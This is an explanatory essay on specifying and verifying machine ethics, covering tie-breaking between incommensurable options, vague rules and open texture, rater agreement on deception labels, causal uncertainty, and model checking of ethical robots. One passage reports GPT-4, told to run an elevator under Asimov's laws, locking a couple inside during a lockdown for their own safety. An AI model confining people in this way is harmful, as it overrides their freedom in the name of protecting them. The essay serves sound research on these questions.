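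Ties are similarly ambiguous. Two options may be equally good, or neither may be better even though they are not equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the careers were equally good, slightly improving the legal career would make it better than the musical one. Most people think it would not, so the careers are not equal. Philosophers call this the small improvement test.

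In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that machines built as optimisers cannot make this distinction, because a single score always makes one option better or both equal. Listing the options that no other option beats on every count does not help, because that list mixes equal options, incomparable ones and some pairs where the better choice is obvious. Wang sketches an alternative based on a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incomparable if it is permissible to prefer either one. The machine would contain several scoring rules, each with slightly different but defensible weights, and would have a preference only when they all agree.

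For example, in the care robot's case, let *k* be the badness of breaking a confidence, measured in probability of serious harm, and suppose that any value of *k* from 0.05 to 0.20 is defensible. The total badness of a reminder is 0.18, and that of notifying the nurse is 0.06 + *k*.

| Comparison | Lowest *k* (0.05) | Highest *k* (0.20) | After a small improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind or notify the nurse | nurse, 0.11 against 0.18 | remind, 0.18 against 0.26 | reminder's risk falls to 0.17: still divided |
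| Call the daughter or notify the nurse | equal at 0.11 | equal at 0.26 | nurse's risk falls to 0.05: nurse wins on every *k* |

The reminder and the nurse are incomparable, while the daughter and the nurse are tied. Wang has not tested the method and expects it to take more time and resources than a single score. The method also moves the difficulty to choosing the range of weights. If the developers considered only values of *k* up to 0.10 defensible, every rule would favour the nurse and the hard choice would disappear.

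A strict ranking avoids incomparability by stipulating which value outweighs the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Griffin calls it "trumping" when any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another. The priorities in *Formal Raising* work this way, so one breach of the harm limit outweighs any number of broken confidences. This makes the program's answers definite, but few people think a small risk of harm outweighs any loss of privacy, however large.

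### When a tie-breaker is defensible

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when they decide based on reasons, and pick when they take one of several options without a preference, as with identical tins on a shelf. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone also separates picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss, and holds that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification.

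A program that always takes the first item on its list is picking rather than running a lottery. If the list is alphabetical, the care robot will call the daughter every time. This does little harm in one home, but in a hospital where two patients are equally in need, the same rule would always favour the patient whose name comes first. A lottery gives both patients the same chance, and its odds are public.

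A random tie-breaker is defensible when the options count as equal under the small improvement test and the robot sticks to its choice, which Winfield's rescue robot did not. Randomness is harder to defend when the options are incomparable and important. Wang accepts an arbitrary choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that the choice between two such options may matter very much, even though neither is better. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies her idea to the different groups affected by an AI system and concludes that developers should settle these choices through open deliberation. For a care robot, that would mean deciding before deployment whether a refused reminder justifies a call.

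Task value is a reasonable tie-breaker when the remaining options are ethically equal. Kolker and colleagues want a planner to be able to reach morally neutral goals as efficiently as possible, and it is fine for a robot to take the shorter of two harmless routes. Task value is less suitable for the care robot with a harm limit of 0.35. Waiting and reminding both pass, and task value selects reminding, which is the better result. But the two actions differ in risk by 0.12, and the robot avoids the worse one only because its job is to give out medicine. A robot whose job was to save power would wait. If a difference between two options matters morally, it should be in the constraints or the ranking, where people can inspect it.

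Handing the decision to a person makes sense when that person has the authority to decide, can answer in time and is allowed to know what the question reveals. The patient has the authority to choose between calling the daughter and calling the nurse, and the robot can ask without breaking a confidence. Wang points out that asking does not work for a self-driving car, which may face many hard choices in a short drive and would create a danger by handing each one to the passenger. People have to choose the tie-breaker for such fast decisions in advance. The care robot has more time, but it still needs a default in case the patient has fallen asleep.

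## How vague terms and uncertain causal models leave behaviour open

The determinacy test starts from a list of actions already labelled with whether each one deceives the patient and how likely it is to cause serious harm. If either label is open to dispute, a specification can pass the test and still leave the robot's behaviour undecided.

Suppose three hard rules forbid the care robot to deceive, break a confidence or take any action with more than a 0.20 probability of serious harm. Last year the patient agreed that carers could mix tablets into yoghurt on days when swallowing was difficult, and nobody has discussed it since. People could reasonably disagree about whether hiding the medicine today would be deception.

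| Label for hiding the medicine | Permitted set | Action with highest task value | Probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceives | remind | remind | 0.18 |
| Does not deceive | remind, hide | hide | 0.02 |

The specification selects exactly one action in each row, so the test finds no problem. But which action it selects depends on whatever decides whether the word "deceives" applies, which may be a line of code, a trained classifier or a person. Drechsler and Plump concede that if this label is wrong, even a correct proof does not guarantee the right action.

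### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that every general term has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubt, which he called open texture. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on formally verified law, repeats his best-known example. A ban on vehicles in the park plainly covers cars, but may or may not cover toy cars, bicycles or a tank that serves as a war memorial. For the care robot, telling the patient that a tablet is a sweet falls in the core of "deceives". The yoghurt falls in the penumbra, as does saying "the nurse is coming on Thursday" without mentioning that the robot asked her to come.

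If Hart is right, any finite set of rules written in general terms will leave some cases undecided, although most cases are clear. The vagueness may be deliberate. Legislators use words such as "reasonable" and "unconscionable" to give courts discretion, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains.

People often settle doubtful cases by asking what a rule is for. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment about an apartment owner who bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the text of the rule but not its purpose. People consider both when they judge whether the guest has violated the rule, which a checker that stores only the text cannot do.

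Interpreting a rule by its purpose can also mislead. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked the language model GPT-4 to run an elevator under Asimov's laws, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. After receiving news that a deadly virus had put the city in lockdown, the model locked a couple in the elevator for their own safety. It treated the risk of infection outside as harm but not, at first, the confinement.

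A program can at least show how its conclusions depend on a vague term. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a logic program for legal decisions, including whether a theft was robbery or snatching. The answer depends on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body, which has no objective measure. The program therefore tries every level of adherence and derives a separate set of conclusions from each. If a photograph shows a gap between a handbag and the victim's waist, the user adds a constraint that removes the levels inconsistent with the photograph. A care robot's checker could treat "deceives" the same way, in which case it would return both rows of the yoghurt table and the determinacy test would flag the case.

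### Rule-following

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more radical doubt in 1953. He wrote, in a remark quoted in *Metis AI* (2026), that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action can be interpreted as following the rule. Saul Kripke illustrated the problem in 1982 with someone who has never added a number as large as 57. He defined "quus" as an operation that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. All of this person's past calculations fit both operations. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 + 57. A further rule for interpreting "plus" does not help, since it would need interpreting too.

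The same problem arises for a classifier that learns "deceives" from 500 labelled cases. Countless other concepts agree with "deceives" on all 500 and differ on the next one. Hart's argument applies only to cases outside the core of a term, whereas Kripke's also applies to cases within it. If Kripke's argument succeeds, neither the text of a finite rule set nor any number of examples is enough to determine how the rules apply to a new case.

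The rule-following argument applies equally to people and even to arithmetic, so it gives no reason to prefer a human rule-follower to a machine. A classifier always returns some label, but the argument leaves open whether that label is correct. Kripke pointed out that machines break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer meant the machine to do. Wittgenstein's answer was that correctness rests on a shared practice. This means that the standard for "deceives" depends on how people use the word, so someone has to keep comparing the classifier's labels with the labels those people would give.

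### Whether morality can be codified

In his 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason", John McDowell drew on Wittgenstein to argue that no set of universal principles captures what a good person knows. He thought that however carefully someone writes the principles, applying them mechanically will eventually give a plainly wrong verdict. Jonathan Dancy reached a similar conclusion from the way reasons depend on context. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but it is no reason at all if you stole the book from a library.

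McDowell and Dancy's claim could be true even if every word had a precise meaning. It would show that any finite set of rules gives a wrong verdict in some case, but not which cases or how often they occur. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that principles can include the conditions under which a fact counts as a reason. Defeasible rules already do this, for example when a patient's consent blocks the duty of secrecy. McDowell and Dancy therefore also need to claim that the list of conditions never ends, which is hard to prove or refute.

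Jahn and colleagues make only the weaker claim that therapy varies too much for anyone to list every rule in advance. That is plausible whoever is right about morality in general, and it gives engineers enough reason to build a machine with some way of handling cases the rules miss.

### Precedent, advisers, reasons and narrow domains

Courts have dealt with vague terms for centuries, partly by following their own earlier rulings. He and colleagues point out that developers who train models on written principles have no comparable institution. A care robot could store a ruling that last year's consent does not cover today's yoghurt, and apply it whenever the same situation came up. This would leave fewer borderline cases, but someone would still have to judge whether a case involving tea instead of yoghurt, or a sleeping pill instead of a heart drug, is similar enough for the ruling to apply.

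A human adviser, such as the one in GRACE, can settle the case at hand, though another adviser might have settled it differently. If the adviser gives a reason as well as a verdict, the reason can cover other cases, and other people can dispute it. For example, "the patient does not know what they are eating" covers tea as well as yoghurt. But reasons contain vague words too. For instance, the rule that GRACE's therapy assistant learned about reporting risks applies when harm is "foreseeable".

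Narrowing the domain seems the most promising response for a machine with only a few kinds of action. *Closing the Loop* lists deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules as parts of law that may suit formal treatment. It adds that even vague tests can have checkable parts, such as a requirement that a court balancing several rights discuss all of them. A care robot's designer could replace "do not deceive" with "put medicine in food only if the patient has agreed today". This rule is easy to check, but it lets the robot call the tablet a sweet. An assistant that talks about anything cannot use this approach for most of its work.

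### How consistently people and models apply labels

Researchers measure consistency by having several raters judge the same cases. They usually report a coefficient, such as Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By convention, an alpha below about 0.67 is too low to rely on, and one above 0.80 is good.

Deception seems easier to label consistently than manipulation. *DECOR* (2026) and *Four Bridges* (2026) report agreement on deception by language models. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) covers manipulation in conversations, and *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) covers simulated agents in New York that others try to lure off their routes.

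| Source | What the raters judged | Raters | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DECOR* | deceptive responses | two experts | 600 scenarios | κ above 0.80 in most domains, 0.55 in education |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | manipulation, from 1 to 5 | two trained annotators | 17 conversations | α = 0.61 |
| *CONSCIENTIA* | progress towards a goal, from 1 to 5 | three language models | 200 transcripts | α = 0.65 |
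| *CONSCIENTIA* | resistance to manipulation, from 1 to 5 | three language models | 200 transcripts | α = 0.20 |

In *Four Bridges*, agreement between annotators on categories of deception had an alpha of 0.71, and individual annotators matched an automatic classifier on 75% to 96% of 24 cases. The two annotators in *The Hidden Puppet Master* gave identical scores to only 35% of conversations. The studies use different scales and materials, so their exact figures are not comparable. The comparison within *CONSCIENTIA* is more informative because the same judges read the same transcripts. They largely agreed on whether an agent was heading for its destination, but not on whether another agent had manipulated it, since a harmless detour looks much like a successful lure. The effect of a hard constraint against manipulation would therefore depend heavily on which person or system applied it.

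A detailed definition of deception helps, but it still sets a default for unclear cases. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that requires the judge to identify who would be misled, what materially false belief the response would create, and what evidence shows that this was deliberate. If the evidence is unclear, the judge must answer "none". This default suits research, where a false accusation would distort the results, but in a veto module it would let doubtful cases through. The patient with the yoghurt may half remember last year's agreement, so it is unclear whether they hold a false belief, and the module would probably allow the robot to hide the medicine.

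### Agreement on written policies

Language models also disagree about how to apply longer documents. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time judge whether responses to user requests complied with OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each pair agreed about 70% of the time, and kappa for all three was 0.42. The researchers wrote the requests to force a choice between two values, so agreement would probably be higher on everyday requests.

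A study by He and colleagues found that language models disagreed widely about how to apply the same rules, even in ordinary conversations. They turned 56 principles from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models into rules and had five open models apply each rule to 1,000 conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them. On the five most disputed rules, telling every model to use the same method of interpretation, such as a narrow or a broad reading, generally reduced the disagreement.

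Some of the variation comes from how a program combines principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested short lists of principles for choosing the better of two responses. When two different models both rated a principle as relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% within a single model. With the principles held fixed, a model that read the whole list and a simple majority vote among the principles chose the same response in only 73% of cases. A list of principles therefore does not fully specify behaviour without a rule for combining them.

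More detailed rules can be considerably less ambiguous. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) used one model to audit 37,286 moderation decisions from a large Reddit community against three versions of the same rules. The paper counted a decision as ambiguous if, by the model's assessment, the rules could also support the opposite decision.

| Version of the rules | All decisions ambiguous | Removals ambiguous |
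|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 18.2% | 32.0% |
| With short descriptions and examples | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full text with exceptions and worked cases | 7.4% | 10.2% |

Most of the gain came from the short descriptions. One model did all the auditing, so the figures depend on its judgments, and human moderators might find different gaps. O'Herlihy and Català, who work for Reddit, also defend some vagueness, because overly specific policies can create loopholes.

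Long definitions may work better for models than for people. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave three people and three language models the same definition documents, one of them over 300 lines long. The people failed to agree unanimously on whether to label a conversation as non-violent crime in 30.1% of 392 test conversations, compared with 8.4% for the models. For harassment, the rates were close, at 4.3% and 3.8%. The people often chose a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without applying the definition they had been given. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco's AI security business, which has an interest in automated labelling. The models may also agree on wrong labels, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

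A designer can test a rule before using it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask a range of people whether a policy allows each of several concrete cases. If *x* is the average share of "yes" answers for a case, its disagreement score is

d = 4x(1 − x)

A case scores 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly split, and a policy's ambiguity is the average score across cases. If seven people in ten say that the rule against deception forbids the yoghurt, the score is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84. The human test covered 20 university speech policies and 20 real controversies, with 30 American adults per policy. Scores from simulated raters correlated at only 0.48 with the human scores, so simulation cannot yet replace human raters. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy is worked worse. On a set of policies written to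 sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the model ranked them in almost the reverse order.

Even a small error rate matters when a proposer can try again after a veto. If the checker passes 5% of deceptive plans and its errors are independent, a proposer that submits 20 such plans has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through.

### Different causal graphs, same data

The care robot's probabilities of harm depend on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. As with the second drug in the patient records, the same data may fit several graphs. Another set of invented records covers missed doses, confusion and falls. Half of the patients missed a dose, and 60% of them were confused, compared with 20% of those who took it. Of the confused patients, 30% fell, compared with 10% of the others. These rates were the same whether or not the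 patients had taken the dose.

Missing a dose may cause confusion, which causes falls, or confusion may cause both the missed doses and the falls. Both causal graphs fit all the recorded data, but they predict different effects if the robot makes sure that a patient takes the dose.

| Graph | Risk of a fall if the patient takes the dose | Risk if the patient misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dose → confusion → fall | 14% | 22% |
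| Missed dose ← confusion → fall | 18% | 18% |

Giving the dose meets a 15% limit on falls under the first graph but exceeds it under the second. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved that two graphs without hidden variables imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, where arrows from two unconnected variables meet. Neither graph here has a collider. Data on when patients became confused could help to decide between the graphs, as could a trial that changed who received a dose.

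### Bounds when nobody recorded severity

Hidden variables make the problem worse. Among the 10,000 patients who missed a dose, the risk of harm after adjusting for severity was 6% with notification and 30% without it. If nobody had recorded severity, the service's records would show only that 470 of the 2,000 patients whose nurse was notified came to harm, as did 1,700 of the other 8,000.

To find the risk if carers notified a nurse about everyone, split the patients into those two groups. For the 2,000, the result is already known. For the 8,000, the records show what happened without notification but not what would have happened with it. Let *h* be the unknown fraction of them who would have come to harm:

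P(harm | do(notify)) = (470 + 8,000h) / 10,000 = 0.047 + 0.8h

Since *h* can be anything from 0 to 1, the risk lies between 4.7% and 84.7%. The same reasoning applies to waiting. Let *k* be the fraction of the 2,000 notified patients who would have come to harm without notification:

P(harm | do(wait)) = (1,700 + 2,000k) / 10,000 = 0.17 + 0.2k

This gives a range from 17% to 37%. Each range is as wide as the share of patients who received the other action, so more records of the same kind would not narrow it. The calculation assumes only that notifying a nurse about one patient does not affect another, and that the robot's call would work like a carer's. The economist Charles Manski is known for developing such bounds.

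A 10% limit on the probability of serious harm now rules out waiting, whatever the hidden causes are. The limit alone doesn't determine whether notification is allowed, because notification meets it only if at most 530 of the 8,000 patients, or about 6.6%, would have come to harm even with a nurse's help. A clinician may be able to judge whether that is realistic, even without knowing the exact figure.

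### Acting on a range

The designer still has to decide what the robot does with such a range. The table omits confidentiality and compares only notifying and waiting.

| Response | Risk used for notifying | Risk used for waiting | Passes the 10% limit | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: take the highest possible value | 84.7% | 37% | neither | wait |
| Average-case: take the midpoint | 44.7% | 27% | neither | wait |
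| Information-seeking: recover severity from patients' notes | 6% | 30% | notify | notify |

If no action is permitted, a cautious robot would choose waiting because its worst case is less bad, even though waiting is the only action already known to break the limit. Minimising the greatest possible regret, meaning the extra risk compared with the better action, also leads to waiting. Notifying could be up to 67.7 percentage points worse than waiting, while waiting could be at most 32.3 points worse than notifying.

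The records don't support the average-case response, although it looks more balanced. Its midpoint amounts to assuming that half of the 8,000 patients would have come to harm if a nurse had been told. A better-founded assumption is that notifying a nurse never harms a patient who would otherwise have been fine. The 6,300 patients who stayed well without notification would then have stayed well with it, so the highest possible risk of notifying falls to (470 + 1,700) / 10,000 = 21.7%. The 470 who came to harm despite notification would also have come to harm without it, which raises the lowest possible risk of waiting to the same 21.7%. Under this assumption, notifying is at least as safe as waiting, although its risk may still exceed 10%. If the assumption is wrong, perhaps because nurses sometimes give a drug that causes a bad reaction, this conclusion no longer follows.

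Looking for more information gives the best answer here. Since waiting has already been ruled out, the service needs to know only how severe the illness is in the 2,000 notified patients and roughly how common severe illness is among the rest. But finding this out takes days, and a robot that delays its decision while the patient goes without medicine is waiting. The search should therefore happen before deployment. During an emergency, the robot needs a default that someone has already chosen after considering these ranges.

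### Variables and time horizons

A verdict can also depend on what the model leaves out. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues use HERA in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* to decide whether a smart home should switch off the lights. Saving electricity scores 1, and poor visibility scores −10 in the evening but 0 at night, when people are asleep. Switching off therefore scores −9 in the evening and 1 at night. A model without a variable for the time of day would have to give the same verdict for both. Even with that variable, the system would switch off the lights on a resident who gets up at three in the morning, unless someone had added a context for that situation.

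A variable that is too coarse causes a similar problem. Suppose carers made half of the notifications within an hour and half the next day, for patients with the same mix of illness, and the adjusted risks were 2% and 10% respectively. A model with a single variable for "notified" would give a risk of 6% for both. With a limit of 8%, it would wrongly approve a call the next day.

The time horizon matters because today's action can affect later ones. Suppose that a patient whose confidence the robot breaks hides every later missed dose, so that each of those carries the 0.30 risk of waiting. A patient who gets a reminder keeps confiding in the robot and gets a reminder each time. If the risks are independent, the totals are:

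| Missed doses counted | Notify the nurse the first time | Remind every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 18% |
| 2 | 34% | 33% |
| 3 | 54% | 45% |

Notifying is much safer than reminding over one dose, almost equally safe over two, and less safe over three. A limit on the probability of harm is incomplete until its author states the period it covers and which of the patient's later reactions the model must include.

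## Verifying the finished system

A proof about a machine cannot settle whether hiding medicine in yoghurt is deception, or whether missed doses cause falls. It takes an answer to each such question as given and shows what follows. The claim has this form:

**Given this model M of the world and these labels L, every run of the system satisfies the property φ.**

A run is one complete history of the machine and its surroundings. The labels specify which statements, such as "the robot is deceiving the patient", are true in each state. The property is usually a formula in temporal logic.

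Such a claim can be true while the care robot still does wrong. M may leave out a confused patient's reaction to a reminder. Under L, the yoghurt may count as honest. φ may not express what people wanted, and the program on the robot may differ from the one in the proof. Drechsler and Plump compare this with the verification of computer chips, where a proof covers the modelled design but not errors in the model itself.

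*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* separates two kinds of property worth proving. The first concerns the implementation, for example that the program always selects the least bad action according to its theory. The second concerns whether the rules give the right answer in particular scenarios. A program can have every property of the first kind and still apply a bad theory.

### Model checking

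Most proofs in this field use model checking. A program called a model checker explores every state that a finite-state model of the system can reach. It then either confirms that a given property holds or returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property.

Suppose the care robot reminds the patient first and notifies the nurse only after a refusal. A very small model of this has four states:

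| State | What the robot does | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dose missed | reminds the patient | 2 or 3 |
| 2. Dose taken | nothing more | 2 |
| 3. Reminder refused | calls the nurse | 3 (no answer) or 4 |
| 4. Nurse informed | nothing more | 4 |

The property "the robot never calls the nurse before the patient has refused a reminder" holds because the robot calls the nurse only in state 3. The system does not satisfy ◇(taken ∨ informed), where ◇ means "eventually", which requires that the patient eventually takes the dose or the nurse is eventually informed. In the counterexample, the system goes from state 1 to state 3 and stays there forever because the nurse never picks up.

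Testing would probably miss this. If the nurse answers nine calls in ten, ten unanswered calls in a row would occur about once in ten billion attempts. A model checker covers every possible run, however unlikely. The designer can then give the robot someone else to call, or add the assumption that the nurse eventually answers. The assumption makes the proof succeed without changing what the robot does, so anyone who relies on the proof needs to know about it.

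### A robot, a hole and two humans

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to the consequence engine that Winfield had built for small wheeled robots. They rewrote the engine as a separate component with eight parts:

⟨ce, ag, ξ, A, An, SA, EP, f⟩

- ce and ag are the names of the engine and of the agent it serves.
- ξ is the environment, real or simulated, which supplies predictions.
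- A is the list of available actions.
- An is the same list with the predicted outcomes attached to each action.
- SA is the list of actions that survive the ethical filter.
- EP is the order of priority among the parties, such as humans before robots.
- f gives each outcome a number for its severity.

The engine works in two steps. It first simulates each action in A and records the results in An. It then filters the actions for one party at a time. For a party *h* and a set of actions *S*, the filter keeps

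best(h, S) = { a in S : harm(h, a) ≤ harm(h, a′) for every a′ in S }

where harm(h, a) is the sum of the severities of all outcomes predicted for *h*. With humans ahead of robots, the surviving actions are

SA = best(robots, best(humans, A))

In Winfield's example with one human heading for a hole, the filter keeps only "ahead right", the move least dangerous to the human. If a wall blocked that move, the other three would be equally dangerous to the human. The filter would then drop "straight ahead", which also sends the robot into the hole, leaving two moves that something outside the engine would have to choose between.

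Model checking requires a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues could not model the physical experiment exactly. They used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot picked the square closest to its goal from those allowed by the ethical filter.

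The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that no human ever fell into the hole, because some did. In some runs the hole lay between the robot and an endangered human, and the robot could not reach the human in a straight line without falling in.

The researchers therefore proved something weaker. If the robot has a safe path to human 1 and believes that human 1 is in danger, it never comes to believe that human 1 has fallen into the hole. The same holds for human 2. Together, these results are surprising, because one would expect cases in which both humans are in danger and the robot can save only one. But whenever both were in danger, the hole happened to block the way to human 2, so the robot had no safe path to human 2 and the second result did not apply.

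The tie-breaker, a rule about distance, caused this. At the first step nobody was in danger yet, so the ethical filter ranked all the safe squares equally. The tie-breaker then sent the robot to a far corner every time, and that corner was badly placed for reaching human 2. Dennis and colleagues note that a random choice among equally placed squares would have changed the outcome.

They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never fell into the hole, while human 2 fell in with probability 0.71875. The engine gave the two humans equal priority, so the difference came entirely from the layout and a rule with no ethical content. The proved property still holds when human 2 falls in this often, because it applies only once a safe path exists and does not restrict where the robot stands before then. The engine simulates only one action ahead, so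 unlike a shield, which is calculated backward, it cannot avoid positions from which every later option is bad.

These probabilities are a poor guide to how real robots behave. At least one of the two humans always survives in the grid, but the physical robot often saved neither. The grid robot could also cross the whole arena in one step, and the humans moved differently in the two setups.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without a simulated world. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. The checker explored all 2¹⁶ (65,536) cases and proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action has the same prediction. This result does not depend on a grid or on how people move. It shows that the engine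 applies its priorities correctly to any predictions it receives, but does not show that they are accurate.

### Choosing among plans

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied the same approach to an unmanned aircraft that chooses among whole plans. They proved that the agent selects the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The aircraft therefore still satisfies the property if it lands in a crowded field that it believes is empty.

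In the ranking Dennis describes in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a plan that violates a concern is worse than one that violates none. If both plans violate some, the concerns they share are set aside, and the plan with the more serious remaining violation is worse. If their worst remaining violations are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse. In one scenario, an aircraft can turn left and damage itself and airport equipment, turn right and damage itself and perhaps hit people, or continue and risk hitting a manned aircraft. Both turns damage the aircraft, so the comparison between them is between damaging equipment and perhaps hitting people, and the aircraft turns left.

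The researchers explored the possibilities in three ways:

- They used plans without any content and tried every combination of violated concerns.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences and varied which plans were available.
- They fixed the plans and varied whether each one succeeded.

The first check tests the implementation for any set of plans, and the second tests whether the policy gives sensible results in a specific emergency. In this emergency, an aircraft must land, and the policy prioritises people, then animals, then the aircraft itself, then property. The aircraft can land in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field under power lines or in a field with people in it. The checker confirmed that the aircraft landed on the road only if no empty field was available. The policy ranks the road and the power lines equally because both threaten only property. The check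 on the empty field does not reveal this tie, but the determinacy test would.

### Verifying the program that runs on the robot

The 2015 and 2016 proofs concerned programs written to be verified. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wanted a proof about the program that controlled their physical Nao robots. They wrote the ethical decision module in a restricted form of Python and built a translator that automatically turns it into a model for the checker. They had learned from the discrepancies between the grid and the earlier experiments how hard it is to extract an accurate model from ordinary robot code by hand.

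The module compares tasks according to a version of Asimov's laws. The checker supplied every possible result of the comparisons, without any assumption about how the world works, and proved one property for each law:

1. If the robot selects a task, no alternative was better for the human's safety.
2. If an alternative was closer to what the human had ordered, the selected task was safer for the human.
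3. If an alternative was safer for the robot, the selected task was better on one of the two higher laws.

The formula printed for the first property swaps the two tasks, so it would fail whenever the robot picked the safer one. The paper's explanation in words makes the intention clear, so this is presumably a misprint. A similar mistake in the formula given to the checker could produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

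| Number of tasks compared | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, no assumptions | too many | abandoned after a week |
| Three, with consistent comparisons | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

One extra task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, even after the researchers added assumptions to reduce it. They assumed that if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, then task 1 beats task 3. The proof that the robot always selects a task needs this assumption, because without it the checker also found runs in which the three tasks beat one another in a circle and the program selected none. The researchers argued informally that distances in real space satisfy the assumption, and they pointed to a method for monitoring such assumptions while a robot operates.

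In one of the physical experiments, the robot compared five tasks, more than the checker could handle. Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks enough because the module generates three extra tasks at a time. Each property also compares only two tasks, so a result for three probably extends to five. But that extension relies on human reasoning and isn't part of the machine-checked proof.

They generally hold that nobody can show that a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but that one can show that it acts for the right reasons. This suits a court or an accident investigator, but is less reassuring to a patient, who also depends on the sensors being right.

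### Homes with changing rules

The smart home in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* updates its ethical model as circumstances change, for example at night or when a fire starts. Dennis and colleagues checked one safety property across every combination and sequence of contexts: whenever the system believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house.

□(believes fire → ◇ attempts evacuation)

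The property held for a utilitarian version of the system and for a Kantian one. The Kantian principle only vetoes actions. On a quiet evening it permits every action, and it does not rank turning on the lights above evacuating the house. The Kantian version therefore uses the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the permitted actions, so its proof applies to the Kantian veto and the utilitarian reasoner together.

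They envisage residents editing the system's values themselves. A checker could check the property again after each edit. If the new values would leave people in a burning house, the checker would produce a counterexample describing the situation in which this happens.

A third version, based on double effect, did not behave as its designers intended. In the model given in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, having the lights on has a utility of −1, for the electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. In the dark, people need the lights on to see their way out. The lights are therefore a bad means to a good end, so double effect forbids the plan and the home does not evacuate. In daylight the same home would let everyone out, because nobody would need the lights.

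Each line of that model looks reasonable, and a resident would probably approve it if asked. This is the paper's main evidence that approval by the people affected cannot replace verification. The designers could not at first agree on a remedy, but they now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of having the lights on, which makes it a side effect. That repair is sensible, but it works the same way as dividing the bridge push into an impact and a death, which made double effect permit the push. A proof about the repaired model would not show which divisions are legitimate.

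### Fairness properties and their labels

*Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya T.V. and Rao, 2025) combines obligation and time in one logic. A statement is obligatory at a given moment if it is true at that moment in every ideal alternative to the actual world. With the operators □ (always) and ◇ (eventually), one can write requirements such as "it is always the case that anyone labelled a likely reoffender may eventually appeal".

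The tests covered two systems, one that predicts loan approvals and COMPAS, which courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS passed two of the five properties written for it, on assessing people with prior offences and on appeals. The three it failed concerned sensitive attributes, such as race, and the labelling of people with no prior offences. The loan system also failed some of its properties.

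Priya T.V. and Rao gave a set of recorded decisions to Z3, a logic solver, and checked whether the records were consistent with each property. They make clear that this was not full model checking. The check did not cover how COMPAS reaches its scores.

A bigger problem lies in the labels. The solver needs each term in the properties to correspond to something in the records, and the correspondence is often poor:

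| Term in the properties | What counts as true in the records |
|---|---|
| The system labels the person a reoffender | risk score of 5 or more |
| The system considers the person's sensitive attributes | the person is African-American |
| The system assesses the person's risk | the person is marked as having reoffended |
| The system lets the person appeal | the risk category is "High" |

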